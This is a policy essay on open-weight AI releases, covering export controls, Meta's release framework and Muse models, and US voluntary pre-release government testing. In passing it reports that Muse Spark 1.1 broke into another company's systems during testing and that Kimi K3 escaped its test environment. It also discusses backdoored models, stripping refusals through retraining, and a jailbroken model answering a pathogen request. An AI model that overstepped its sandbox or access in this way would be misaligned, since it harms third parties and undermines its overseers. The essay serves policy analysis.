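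The government did act on chips, adding Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List in November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department cited a significant risk that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that they had done so. The listing is closer to Amodei's first proposal than to a ban on models. It may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

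Congress's restrictions on Chinese models apply to government use. Congress ordered the Pentagon in the defence act of December 2025 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Ball claimed that several departments, NASA and Congress had also blocked their own staff from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that Congress had restricted only some uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer, and had allowed exceptions. Both accounts could be accurate, because Ball was describing agencies' own policies and Michael was describing a statute.

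Sharma notes that all the limits Congress has enacted work through government purchasing, and that an outright ban on downloads might be unlawful. These limits may therefore affect a contractor's government work, but an American bank or startup can still run Kimi K3.1 Pro for its ordinary business.

Even for the Pentagon, the security benefit depends on how it would have used the model. Anything an official types into DeepSeek's own app goes to a Chinese company, but no data leaves if the Pentagon runs the weights on an isolated machine. The remaining danger is that the developer trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances, such as by writing insecure code for a particular customer. Testers cannot try every possible request, so a military with other models to choose from has good reason to avoid the risk, even though Huang calls claims of Chinese backdoors a misconception.

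### China's own choice

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and openness. Lambert took this as a direct commitment to China's open models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this interpretation reads too much into one line. In the same speech, Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 Chinese government plan, written before modern language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

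Chinese officials have practical reasons to allow releases. Open models bring international attention and goodwill, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on the high prices of American closed models. They also suit developers that are short of chips.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. The most capable models need expensive hardware, and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely trigger. When Webster wrote in August, British and American government testers had judged recent Chinese models to be significantly behind in hacking ability. Since then GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have narrowed the gap, and their developers still published the weights. Chinese officials evidently tolerated that, though Moonshot cut hacking material from its training data,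 which shows that at least one developer saw a reason for restraint.

The reported plan for export controls might produce a different kind of restriction. A government worried about attacks would want to keep dangerous weights from everyone outside a trusted group, while one worried about losing a technological lead might let domestic companies use the weights freely and keep them only from foreigners. Either policy would stop a developer from posting the weights on Hugging Face, but the second would leave many more copies that someone could leak.

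### What American controls achieve with and without China

If China does not follow, an American restriction helps only until a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model. By the earlier estimates, this would take months for a model as capable as the best closed ones, while restricting a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would give defenders no extra time to prepare for its general abilities. The United States would also lose some influence abroad. A short delay could justify that loss if software companies used it to repair serious flaws, but a permanent ban would continue to reduce American influence after the extra time had run out.

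If China also stopped publishing its most capable models, American controls would achieve much more. Defenders would have time to prepare until a developer in a third country caught up, or until somebody stole and published a closed model. That could be long enough for slow work such as replacing old hospital computers or developing vaccines. Models already public would remain available, and people could keep improving them.

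However, if developers in one country stopped releasing open models, those in the other would have more reason to release theirs. If Chinese developers stopped, an American company could attract most of the world's users with an open model, and the dependence argument would be a reason to publish it. Chinese developers would have the same incentive if American companies stopped. Before giving up that advantage, each government would want some assurance that the other would do the same.

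The American and Chinese governments have agreed on little about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on its risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a commitment about publishing models. Amodei says that safety testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because an epidemic would threaten China too.

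An agreement not to publish certain models would be easier to check than a limit on training them. If Moonshot or Meta put a prohibited model on a public website, the other government would know within hours. Checking whether both sides had tested their models honestly would require inspectors or shared tests, and some officials would hesitate to share the most sensitive test questions about weapons. The agreement would also not address Amodei's greatest fear, because a government that secretly trains a model for its army would not publish it.

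## How Meta decides which models to release

Until a law or an international agreement settles the matter, each developer decides which of its models to publish. Meta published several generations of its Llama models between 2023 and 2025, kept its next models closed, and started publishing weights again in August 2026.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute. The researchers had fine-tuned a version with 13 billion weights to answer questions on military subjects, and called the result ChatBIT.

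Meta's terms prohibited military and espionage uses. The company replied that the army's use was unauthorised, and that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is tiny compared with the text used to train a language model.

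These are reasonable arguments that the case did little harm, especially since Chinese developers soon published much better models, but they don't show that the licence worked. Meta could not take the weights back, and suing a Chinese military institute would have been futile. The violation became known because the researchers published papers about their work, so a secret project would probably have gone unnoticed.

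A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Llama's terms banned such use, so Meta granted an exception, and it made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American contractors more than it had restrained the Chinese army. A government can use licence terms to steer companies that want to obey the law, but it can do little with them to stop a hostile state. The terms also let Meta, a private company, decide which armed forces could lawfully use its model.

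### The framework Meta wrote for itself

Meta published the first version of its rules for deciding whether to release a model, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. It had promised to manage the risks of its models in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies made in May 2024. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026.

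The framework covers models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and any other model likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones elsewhere. Meta watches for eight catastrophic outcomes. Three involve computers: much cheaper or easier cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or large losses, automated attacks that exploit unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a huge scale. Another three involve chemical or biological weapons, ranging from people with little skill acquiring known weapons to experts making new biological ones. In the last two, Meta can no longer test a model properly before using it, or monitor it afterwards.

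Meta's framework lists an outcome only if it would be immediate or impossible to repair, and if nobody could cause it today without general-purpose AI. Meta deals with gradual harm through other processes. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in autumn 2026 might therefore fall largely outside the framework, because the attackers were doing familiar things faster and more cheaply.

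For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are specific ways it could come about, and tests whether the model would help. The results put the model at one of three levels, before any safeguards:

| Level | What puts a model there in the 2026 version | Rule in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
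| High | Deploying it could contribute substantially to a scenario | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could contribute substantially, or deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard would prevent this | Stop | Continue only with safeguards that reduce the risk |

The 2026 changes should place more models in the upper levels, but they also loosen the rule for models there. The earlier test was mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is hard to prove while similar models exist. The new test is whether it would contribute substantially to one. The effect of the looser rule depends heavily on whether Meta judges its own safeguards correctly.

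To rate hacking risk, for example, testers first give the model simple puzzles in several categories and allow ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower and stops testing. Allowing ten attempts makes this screen sensitive, since a model with an independent 13% chance of success at each attempt would solve about 75% of the puzzles. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high-risk until it has undergone more realistic tests. It keeps that rating if, for example, it breaks into a simulated company network from start to finish undetected, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox came close to meeting the second condition, although Meta's scenario concerns flaws that would take experts a month to find, and GLM-5.3 could work from published fixes.

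Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, set the level, and a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Outside experts may help with the tests, but nobody outside the company has a vote on the release. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it has to work with government officials on some threats, because only they have the necessary knowledge.

Meta promises stricter tests for a model whose weights it may publish. Testers must assume that an attacker can retrain the model, so they remove its refusals and train it further in dangerous subjects to find the upper limit of what it can do. This is close to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. Meta's policy, applied strictly, would keep most high-risk models closed, because Meta would have to show that its safeguards withstand retraining, and hardly any safeguard has done so in independent tests.

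Some of the framework's examples are much less demanding. To illustrate what it would accept in biology, Meta cites a test that requires a model to respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% when the tester uses known tricks to get around its refusals. Meta says it may raise these thresholds where the risk is greater. Even a perfect score would provide little assurance that an open-weight model is safe, because users can train it to stop refusing.

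### From Llama to the closed Muse models

In 2024 Zuckerberg strongly supported open release. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future". According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he argued that Meta would give away little by publishing any one model, because competitors would have others nearly as good. But he also said on a podcast that open release might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

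In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability that works for individuals, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. This was consistent with his earlier remarks on a podcast, but Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its models closed. It had just formed an expensive new team to catch up with its rivals, and an expensive model is worth more if competitors can't copy it. We can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered.

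Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. It used the model in its own products and offered selected partners a private preview. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark less accessible than rivals' paid models. Meta hoped to open later versions. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. This judgement did not cover a release of the weights, because each rating under the framework applies only to a particular way of deploying the model.

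Meta (2026) found in July that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the "high" risk level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It released the model after adding several safeguards, which it said reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Any filters or monitoring among them would not have worked if Meta had published the model's weights.

A few weeks later, it emerged that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's internal systems during testing. The Stack reports that the model had internet access by accident, and that Meta blamed the test environment, which an outside testing partner had built. No company or government rule about releasing weights would have prevented this kind of accident, because the model was still with its developer and testers. In the framework, Meta lists developers losing control of an AI system as an emerging risk that needs more research,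 and has set no threshold for it.

### Washington asks to see the models

The US government had been trying for months to see Meta's models before release. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government review their most capable models for up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access.

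That left Meta as the only major American developer outside the arrangement. Officials pressed the company by email to submit its most capable models, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted to check the models for threats ranging from help with cyberattacks to military misuse. The review was voluntary, so Meta broke no rule by staying out.

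Meta's absence from the scheme was still awkward, because Meta accepts in its own framework that some dangers can only be assessed with officials' help, and it had gladly supplied Llama to the same government. It treated the two differently possibly because supplying a model brings it influence and customers, while submitting one for review could delay a launch or produce a finding that the company would have to answer. For the government, Meta was the worst developer to have missing, because officials can still ask for changes to a closed model after its launch but need to test an open one beforehand.

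It is unclear whether Meta has since signed with CAISI. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, it described its own evaluation but no government test.

### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence. The model has 30 billion weights and runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. It was an easy case under the framework. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text, so a model of this size would have to process more than 500 trillion tokens, far more than is usual, to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> limit.

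The harder case was Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model that Meta already offered as a closed service. Meta promised on the same day to publish the weights of a version of the model in the coming weeks, and did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch confirms in its announcement that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2.

Meta's announcement mentions the open version's extra safety training and strong safeguards, but doesn't report what happened when testers tried to remove them by retraining the model. That result is crucial because the previous version, 1.1, was high-risk without safeguards, and a successor is unlikely to be less capable. Meta may have found that the open version was less dangerous than 1.1 even without refusals, or that the extra safety training withstood retraining unusually well. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation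 report would follow soon. Outsiders therefore couldn't examine the full reasoning until the weights were public, when an objection could no longer stop the release.

Meta says it judged the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which has a different name from the April document, so the thresholds may also have changed.

Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's best model when it came out. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out at the start of September, and Meta would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder came out three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta presented it as a match for ChatGPT and Claude, and again said nothing about its weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

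In practice, Meta has been publishing models that are a step or two behind its best. This preserves some of the defenders' head start and protects the product Meta can charge the most for. But Meta has not promised to keep doing this, and it could publish its best model at any time if competition made that attractive.

### Zuckerberg's essay

Together with Glimmer, Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that the main danger of advanced AI is concentrated power. Zuckerberg writes that hoping an absolute power will look after everyone has rarely ended well, and that if a few companies, governments or AI systems control superintelligence, everyone else will do worse. He says the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone, because people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check.

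Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that governments and large institutions could check bad actors because they would have similar models and more computing power. This is plausible for hacking but much less convincing for an engineered epidemic, because more computing power does not get people vaccinated.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems. Giving everyone a system that nobody can reliably control would not create a balance of power. The Muse Spark 1.1 accident, disclosed days before the essay, strengthens the objection.

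The essay's argument about concentrated power supports open release more strongly than Meta practises it. Zuckerberg mostly describes personal agents that Meta would host for billions of people, with free versions and an auction for those who want more computing power. This would spread the use of AI very widely but leave Meta in control of the weights, the machines and any changes to the service. To reduce its own power, Meta would have to publish models good enough for people to leave its service, and so far it has kept the best ones back.

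Zuckerberg's requests to the government partly match its policy. He wants Washington to rethink rules that he says hold back American open models, and to help build power plants and other infrastructure faster. *Zuckerberg’s Superintelligence Memo* lists several more, which can be set beside what the administration had done by early December 2026:

| Zuckerberg's request | The administration's position |
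|---|---|
| Keep export controls on chips for rivals | Added seven firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List in November |
| Do not block foreign open models | Considered several measures but apparently imposed none on Moonshot |
| Allow distillation, and loosen limits on training data | Accepted ordinary distillation but treated industrial-scale copying through fraud as theft |
| Do not slow American releases | Asked developers to submit models voluntarily before release |

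The two sides differ most sharply over distillation. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Taken literally, this principle would also excuse much of what the White House accused Moonshot of doing with Claude, apart from any fraud. The principle would benefit a company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

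Zuckerberg warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, and the government's review can take up to 30 days. Yet Meta took 66 days to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after promising them. Customers could use the hosted model in the meantime, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that a month's delay to the weights alone would be tolerable. A rule that delayed only the weights would also let a developer launch its closed service immediately.

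Zuckerberg proposes instead that developers share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, this would let government engineers find and repair security problems early without delaying the release. It would also give officials useful time to prepare. But an unfinished model can be much weaker than the final one. Officials who had tested only an early checkpoint of GLM-5.3 would have missed its leap in hacking ability, which came from training after the main run. Zuckerberg wants checkpoint sharing to spare developers the wait for a test of the finished weights, but it would work best in addition to that test.

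He also promised that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would be better than leaving everything to two executives, but how much better depends on whether the board can stop a release and who appoints its members. If they are Meta's own directors, Zuckerberg can replace them, because he controls most of the shareholders' votes.

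### What Meta gains from openness

Critics found the essay self-serving. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls it a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy. PPC Land, a site about online marketing, notes that the essay never mentions advertising, Meta's main business.

Meta has commercial reasons to release its models openly. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not rely on selling access to models. Publishing Llama therefore cost it little revenue and put pressure on the prices of companies that did rely on such sales. Outside developers also improved the software around Llama, which Meta could then use in its own products.

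This helps to predict what Meta will do, but it does not make the argument about concentrated power wrong, and several of that argument's supporters have nothing to gain from Meta's success. Meta now sells access to its models, and its plans for personal agents include a paid option for more computing power, so publishing its best weights would increasingly undercut its own sales. Its licences reflect this too, since Muse Spark Open, unlike Glimmer, comes with commercial terms for large users. If a government relied on Meta to supply the world with strong American open models, that supply might shrink as Meta's closed business grew. Nor could a government count on Meta to hold back a dangerous model if releasing it were more profitable.

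Other American developers have different incentives. Each open release by OpenAI risks taking customers from its own closed service, and when it published gpt-oss, it chose a model well below its best. Its commercial interest then matched the state's interest in caution, at least for its strongest models. Nvidia, by contrast, would lose chip sales by holding back a strong open model, so its restraint would have to come from its own safety rules or from outside the company.

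## Voluntary government testing before release

A developer's commercial interests may not favour caution, so a government may want some part in the release decision without taking it over. The mildest arrangement is a partnership in which the developer lets officials test a model before release but still decides whether to release it. Unlike the developer, officials have secret intelligence on what hostile states and criminals are attempting, secure facilities for weapons-related tests, and ways to warn the hospitals, banks and software makers that would face new attacks.

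Under a licensing system, a developer breaks the law if it releases a model without official approval, whereas a developer in a voluntary partnership can legally publish a model's weights even after an alarming test result. A developer that regrets launching a closed model can withdraw the service, but it cannot recall the weights of an open model. A partnership over open models therefore only works if the developer acts on the test results before release.

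### CAISI's testing agreements

The American partnership began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that these were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. The institute would get major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work with the UK to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*.

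When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Meta had not signed, and officials were still pressing it to join in June.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers find out how much a model knows about a subject such as nerve agents, which they mostly can't learn from an ordinary version because it refuses to help.

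NIST says only that the tests cover capabilities and risks related to national security. CAISI's published work on GLM-5.2 gives a better idea, since it covered hacking and sensitive questions in biology. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so some findings may reach only people with security clearance.

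The public has no right to see the test results. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include all the leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Keeping results secret does relatively little harm when the model is closed, because the provider is usually the one who can fix any problem. The cloud companies that host an open model and the businesses that adapt it could also act on a warning, but only if they receive one.

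### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the security agencies a larger role. Under the order, officials develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

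The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

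The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it much later. If officials received a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March and the public some weeks after that. This sequence suits a closed model, whose developer can add customers gradually. A developer that publishes weights usually releases them to everyone at once, so it would have to add an earlier stage for the trusted partners.

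The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the framework. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, but the gap is significant because defenders need much longer to prepare for a new pathogen than for a new software exploit.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. This could make even a short review useful. If testers learned in the first week that a model could break into widely used hospital software, the software's maker would have about three weeks to write a fix before any partner had the model, though persuading thousands of hospitals to install the fix would take longer.

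The Congressional Research Service identifies several ways the scheme could fall short. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could also attract spies and thieves.

### The August framework and its exemption

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and discussed it with AI companies the next day. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who said that open-weight models were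 exempt, and did not limit the exemption to American ones. The difference matters little in practice, because the framework was for American developers anyway.

Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best closed American ones, which was a reasonable basis for giving them less attention at the time. That reason has since weakened. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April started the process that led to the June order. Weeks after the White House exempted open models, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which had results similar to Mythos Preview's in some hacking tests. An American review could not have stopped Z.ai, but an American developer could now publish an open model with the abilities that worried officials in April, and the framework would not ask it to submit the model first.

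Even without the exemption, the phrase "state-of-the-art" could exclude most open models. Ramkumar's sources said that the White House and the makers of closed models could interpret it differently. If the threshold rises whenever a better closed model appears, an open model four months behind will never reach it, however dangerous it becomes. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, would eventually cover open models too.

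A developer could also launch a model as a closed service and publish the weights later, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. Officials might review the closed version at launch, with its filters in place, but have no part in the riskier decision to publish the weights. A sensible framework would treat publishing the weights as a separate release.

### What remains unpublished

Everything known about the exemption comes from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, because the administration has not published the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration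 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

On 30 October the government sent Protect Democracy an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Withheld record | What the index reveals |
|---|---|
| The framework | Seven pages, dated 31 July 2026 |
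| A draft executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority | Seven pages, dated 24 May 2026 |
| Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 28 records and 46 pages, from 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The government argued that releasing some of this material could gravely damage national security, and that the trusted partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments by early November.

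The public therefore does not know what the framework requires, which companies take part, which models it covers or where officials have set the threshold. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI, the British institute whose tests supply much of the public evidence about models' hacking ability.

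### The case against the exemption

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the administration went too far in accommodating supporters of open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he thinks open models should still be reviewed, because any capable model carries foreseeable risks, and publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not remove them.

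MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, had altered another company's internal systems during testing, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. He asks why that plan should excuse the newer version from the tests the older one needed. He also reports that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems, so open models can misbehave in the same way as closed ones.

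Testers can measure what an open model can do without its safeguards. If the developer cannot rely on safeguards after release, the government has more reason to know the model's abilities beforehand. This is a stronger answer to the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them than the one MacCarthy gives. He answers that users can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody considers this a reason to leave them out. His answer is rather weak because the provider of a closed model can notice and respond.

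MacCarthy illustrates the danger with an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The answer confirms that the model's refusals were gone, but MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions were correct or went beyond what a library has. Government biologists with the right clearance could judge that, which is one way officials can add to a company's own tests.

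Small developers could object to the delay. Meta can sell hosted access to a model while it waits to publish the weights, but a startup may have no other product. It may also have few staff to answer officials' questions about its training data and methods. A month is a long wait because the best open model may hold that position only briefly. Moonshot's last two open models, for example, came out about three months apart.

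A testing threshold based on a model's capability would spare most small developers. Ai2's small Olmicro models would need little more than a form. Testing would delay the rare startup that builds one of the world's most capable models, but the government could limit the harm by paying for the tests and promising an answer by a fixed date. Being small is a poor reason to exempt such a startup, because an attacker can do as much with its model's weights as with Meta's.

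Testing before release is harder to arrange for foreign models, since a Chinese developer such as Moonshot is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. American officials can test a Chinese model once it is available as a service or a download, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They can then warn defenders, but they cannot arrange a delay. A month's delay for every American open release would therefore drive users away from American developers, often without helping defenders. Officials could largely avoid this by quickly clearing any model that is no more dangerous than those already public.

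MacCarthy would go further and make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market for both foreign and domestic models. He believes this would also give the United States more leverage in talks with China. He accepts that reviews are enforceable only if the government can ban models that fail them. That would turn a partnership into a licensing system, which depends on whether a government can stop people from downloading banned models. Even if it cannot, voluntary tests of open models can still inform developers and warn defenders.

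### What a test of an open model requires

Testers of an open model have to judge what a capable attacker could turn it into, whereas testers of a closed model can examine roughly what customers will use, including the provider's filters. Developers often remove a model's refusals for CAISI, but that is not enough to test an open model. The testers should also train the model further on dangerous subjects, with a budget similar to a serious attacker's, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

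Suppose officials become worried when a model can complete 50% of a set of simulated break-ins, and a model being tested completes 5% with its safeguards on, 30% with its refusals removed, and 42% after further training on hacking. A closed service using this model might be acceptable with good monitoring. For an open release, the relevant result is 42%, which is close enough to 50% that a modest improvement in attackers' methods would take the model past the limit.

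Attackers' methods will improve, because people keep developing better software for running models as agents and cheaper ways of training them. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, for example, came from additional training alone. Testers cannot know what tools will exist in two years, but they could roughly estimate their effect by measuring how much better a two-year-old open model performs with today's tools. If it completes 12 percentage points more of the break-ins, they might add a similar margin to the new model's score. In the example, that would raise the score to 54%, above the limit.

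Such testing requires deeper access than a normal evaluation. The developer would have to give officials the weights or let them train the model on the developer's machines. For a closed model, a copy in government hands creates a lasting risk of theft. The risk is smaller for a model that the developer is about to publish, although a leak before testing was complete would make the model public regardless of the results.

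The testers also have to examine the exact file that the developer will publish, so a developer that continues training after the test should submit the model again. CAISI can keep assessing a closed model after launch, and the provider can respond to new findings by tightening a filter. But any finding that might change the decision to release an open model has to come before publication. Testers should ask for more time when their results are uncertain, because a mistaken warning may delay the developer by a month, while a mistaken clearance can't be reversed. The June order's 30-day limit may be long enough to run known tests but too short to invent new attacks.

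A government laboratory such as CAISI would have an advantage over developers because it could apply the same malicious fine-tuning to every leading open model and keep the results. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss but not to rival models. With those results, CAISI could tell a developer with some confidence whether its model added to the capabilities already available to attackers.

### Pressure, favouritism and secrecy

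The main objection to the American partnership is that developers may not be free to refuse. Adam Conner argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In the June order, Trump expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing or approval requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

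Critics with different politics reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the scheme as licensing in practice. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

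This is good evidence that the leading closed developers cannot treat the government's requests as optional. In one respect the arrangement is worse for them than licensing, because a company refused a licence can usually appeal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system unless existing law or a new act of Congress authorised it. An informal request is harder to challenge because the company formally agreed to it.

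Favouritism is a related worry. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The administration could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over the content a model may produce.

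Both sources describe what could happen, but neither shows that it has. The index suggests that the trusted partners came from lists the companies had submitted, which would leave officials less room to pick favourites of their own. But officials could still approve some names and reject others, and outsiders cannot check those decisions. Early access would matter less for open models, because everyone eventually gets the weights, but delaying one developer while clearing its rival would matter as much as it does for closed models.

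Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train models to pass published test questions, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help attackers. Officials seem to have less reason to hide the length of the review, its legal basis or the names of participating companies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the government can suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen, and calls for Congress to write rules that would also bind future administrations. Conner also asks for mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and would apply both to restrictions on open models.

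The opposite complaint is that testers in a voluntary scheme, such as CAISI, cannot stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly in their tests. For open models this is currently the more serious problem, because the reported exemption spares them even the informal pressure. CAISI's findings might still deter a developer, since its lawyers, investors and cloud partners would know that it had ignored an official warning. That deterrent is weakest for a company in financial trouble that needs attention for its next model.

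Voluntary testing could also help the government prepare for a mandatory system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order rejects licensing but creates the government benchmark that a workable mandatory system would need. Officials would also write a better law after spending a year testing models. The benefit would be small for open models, though, if officials tested only closed ones.

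### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case outside the debate about open models shows how a partnership can work. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and kept the methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

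On 2 December the NSA had advised organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for these methods. The companies contributed early knowledge, and the government issued a warning with more authority than one from a company selling AI.

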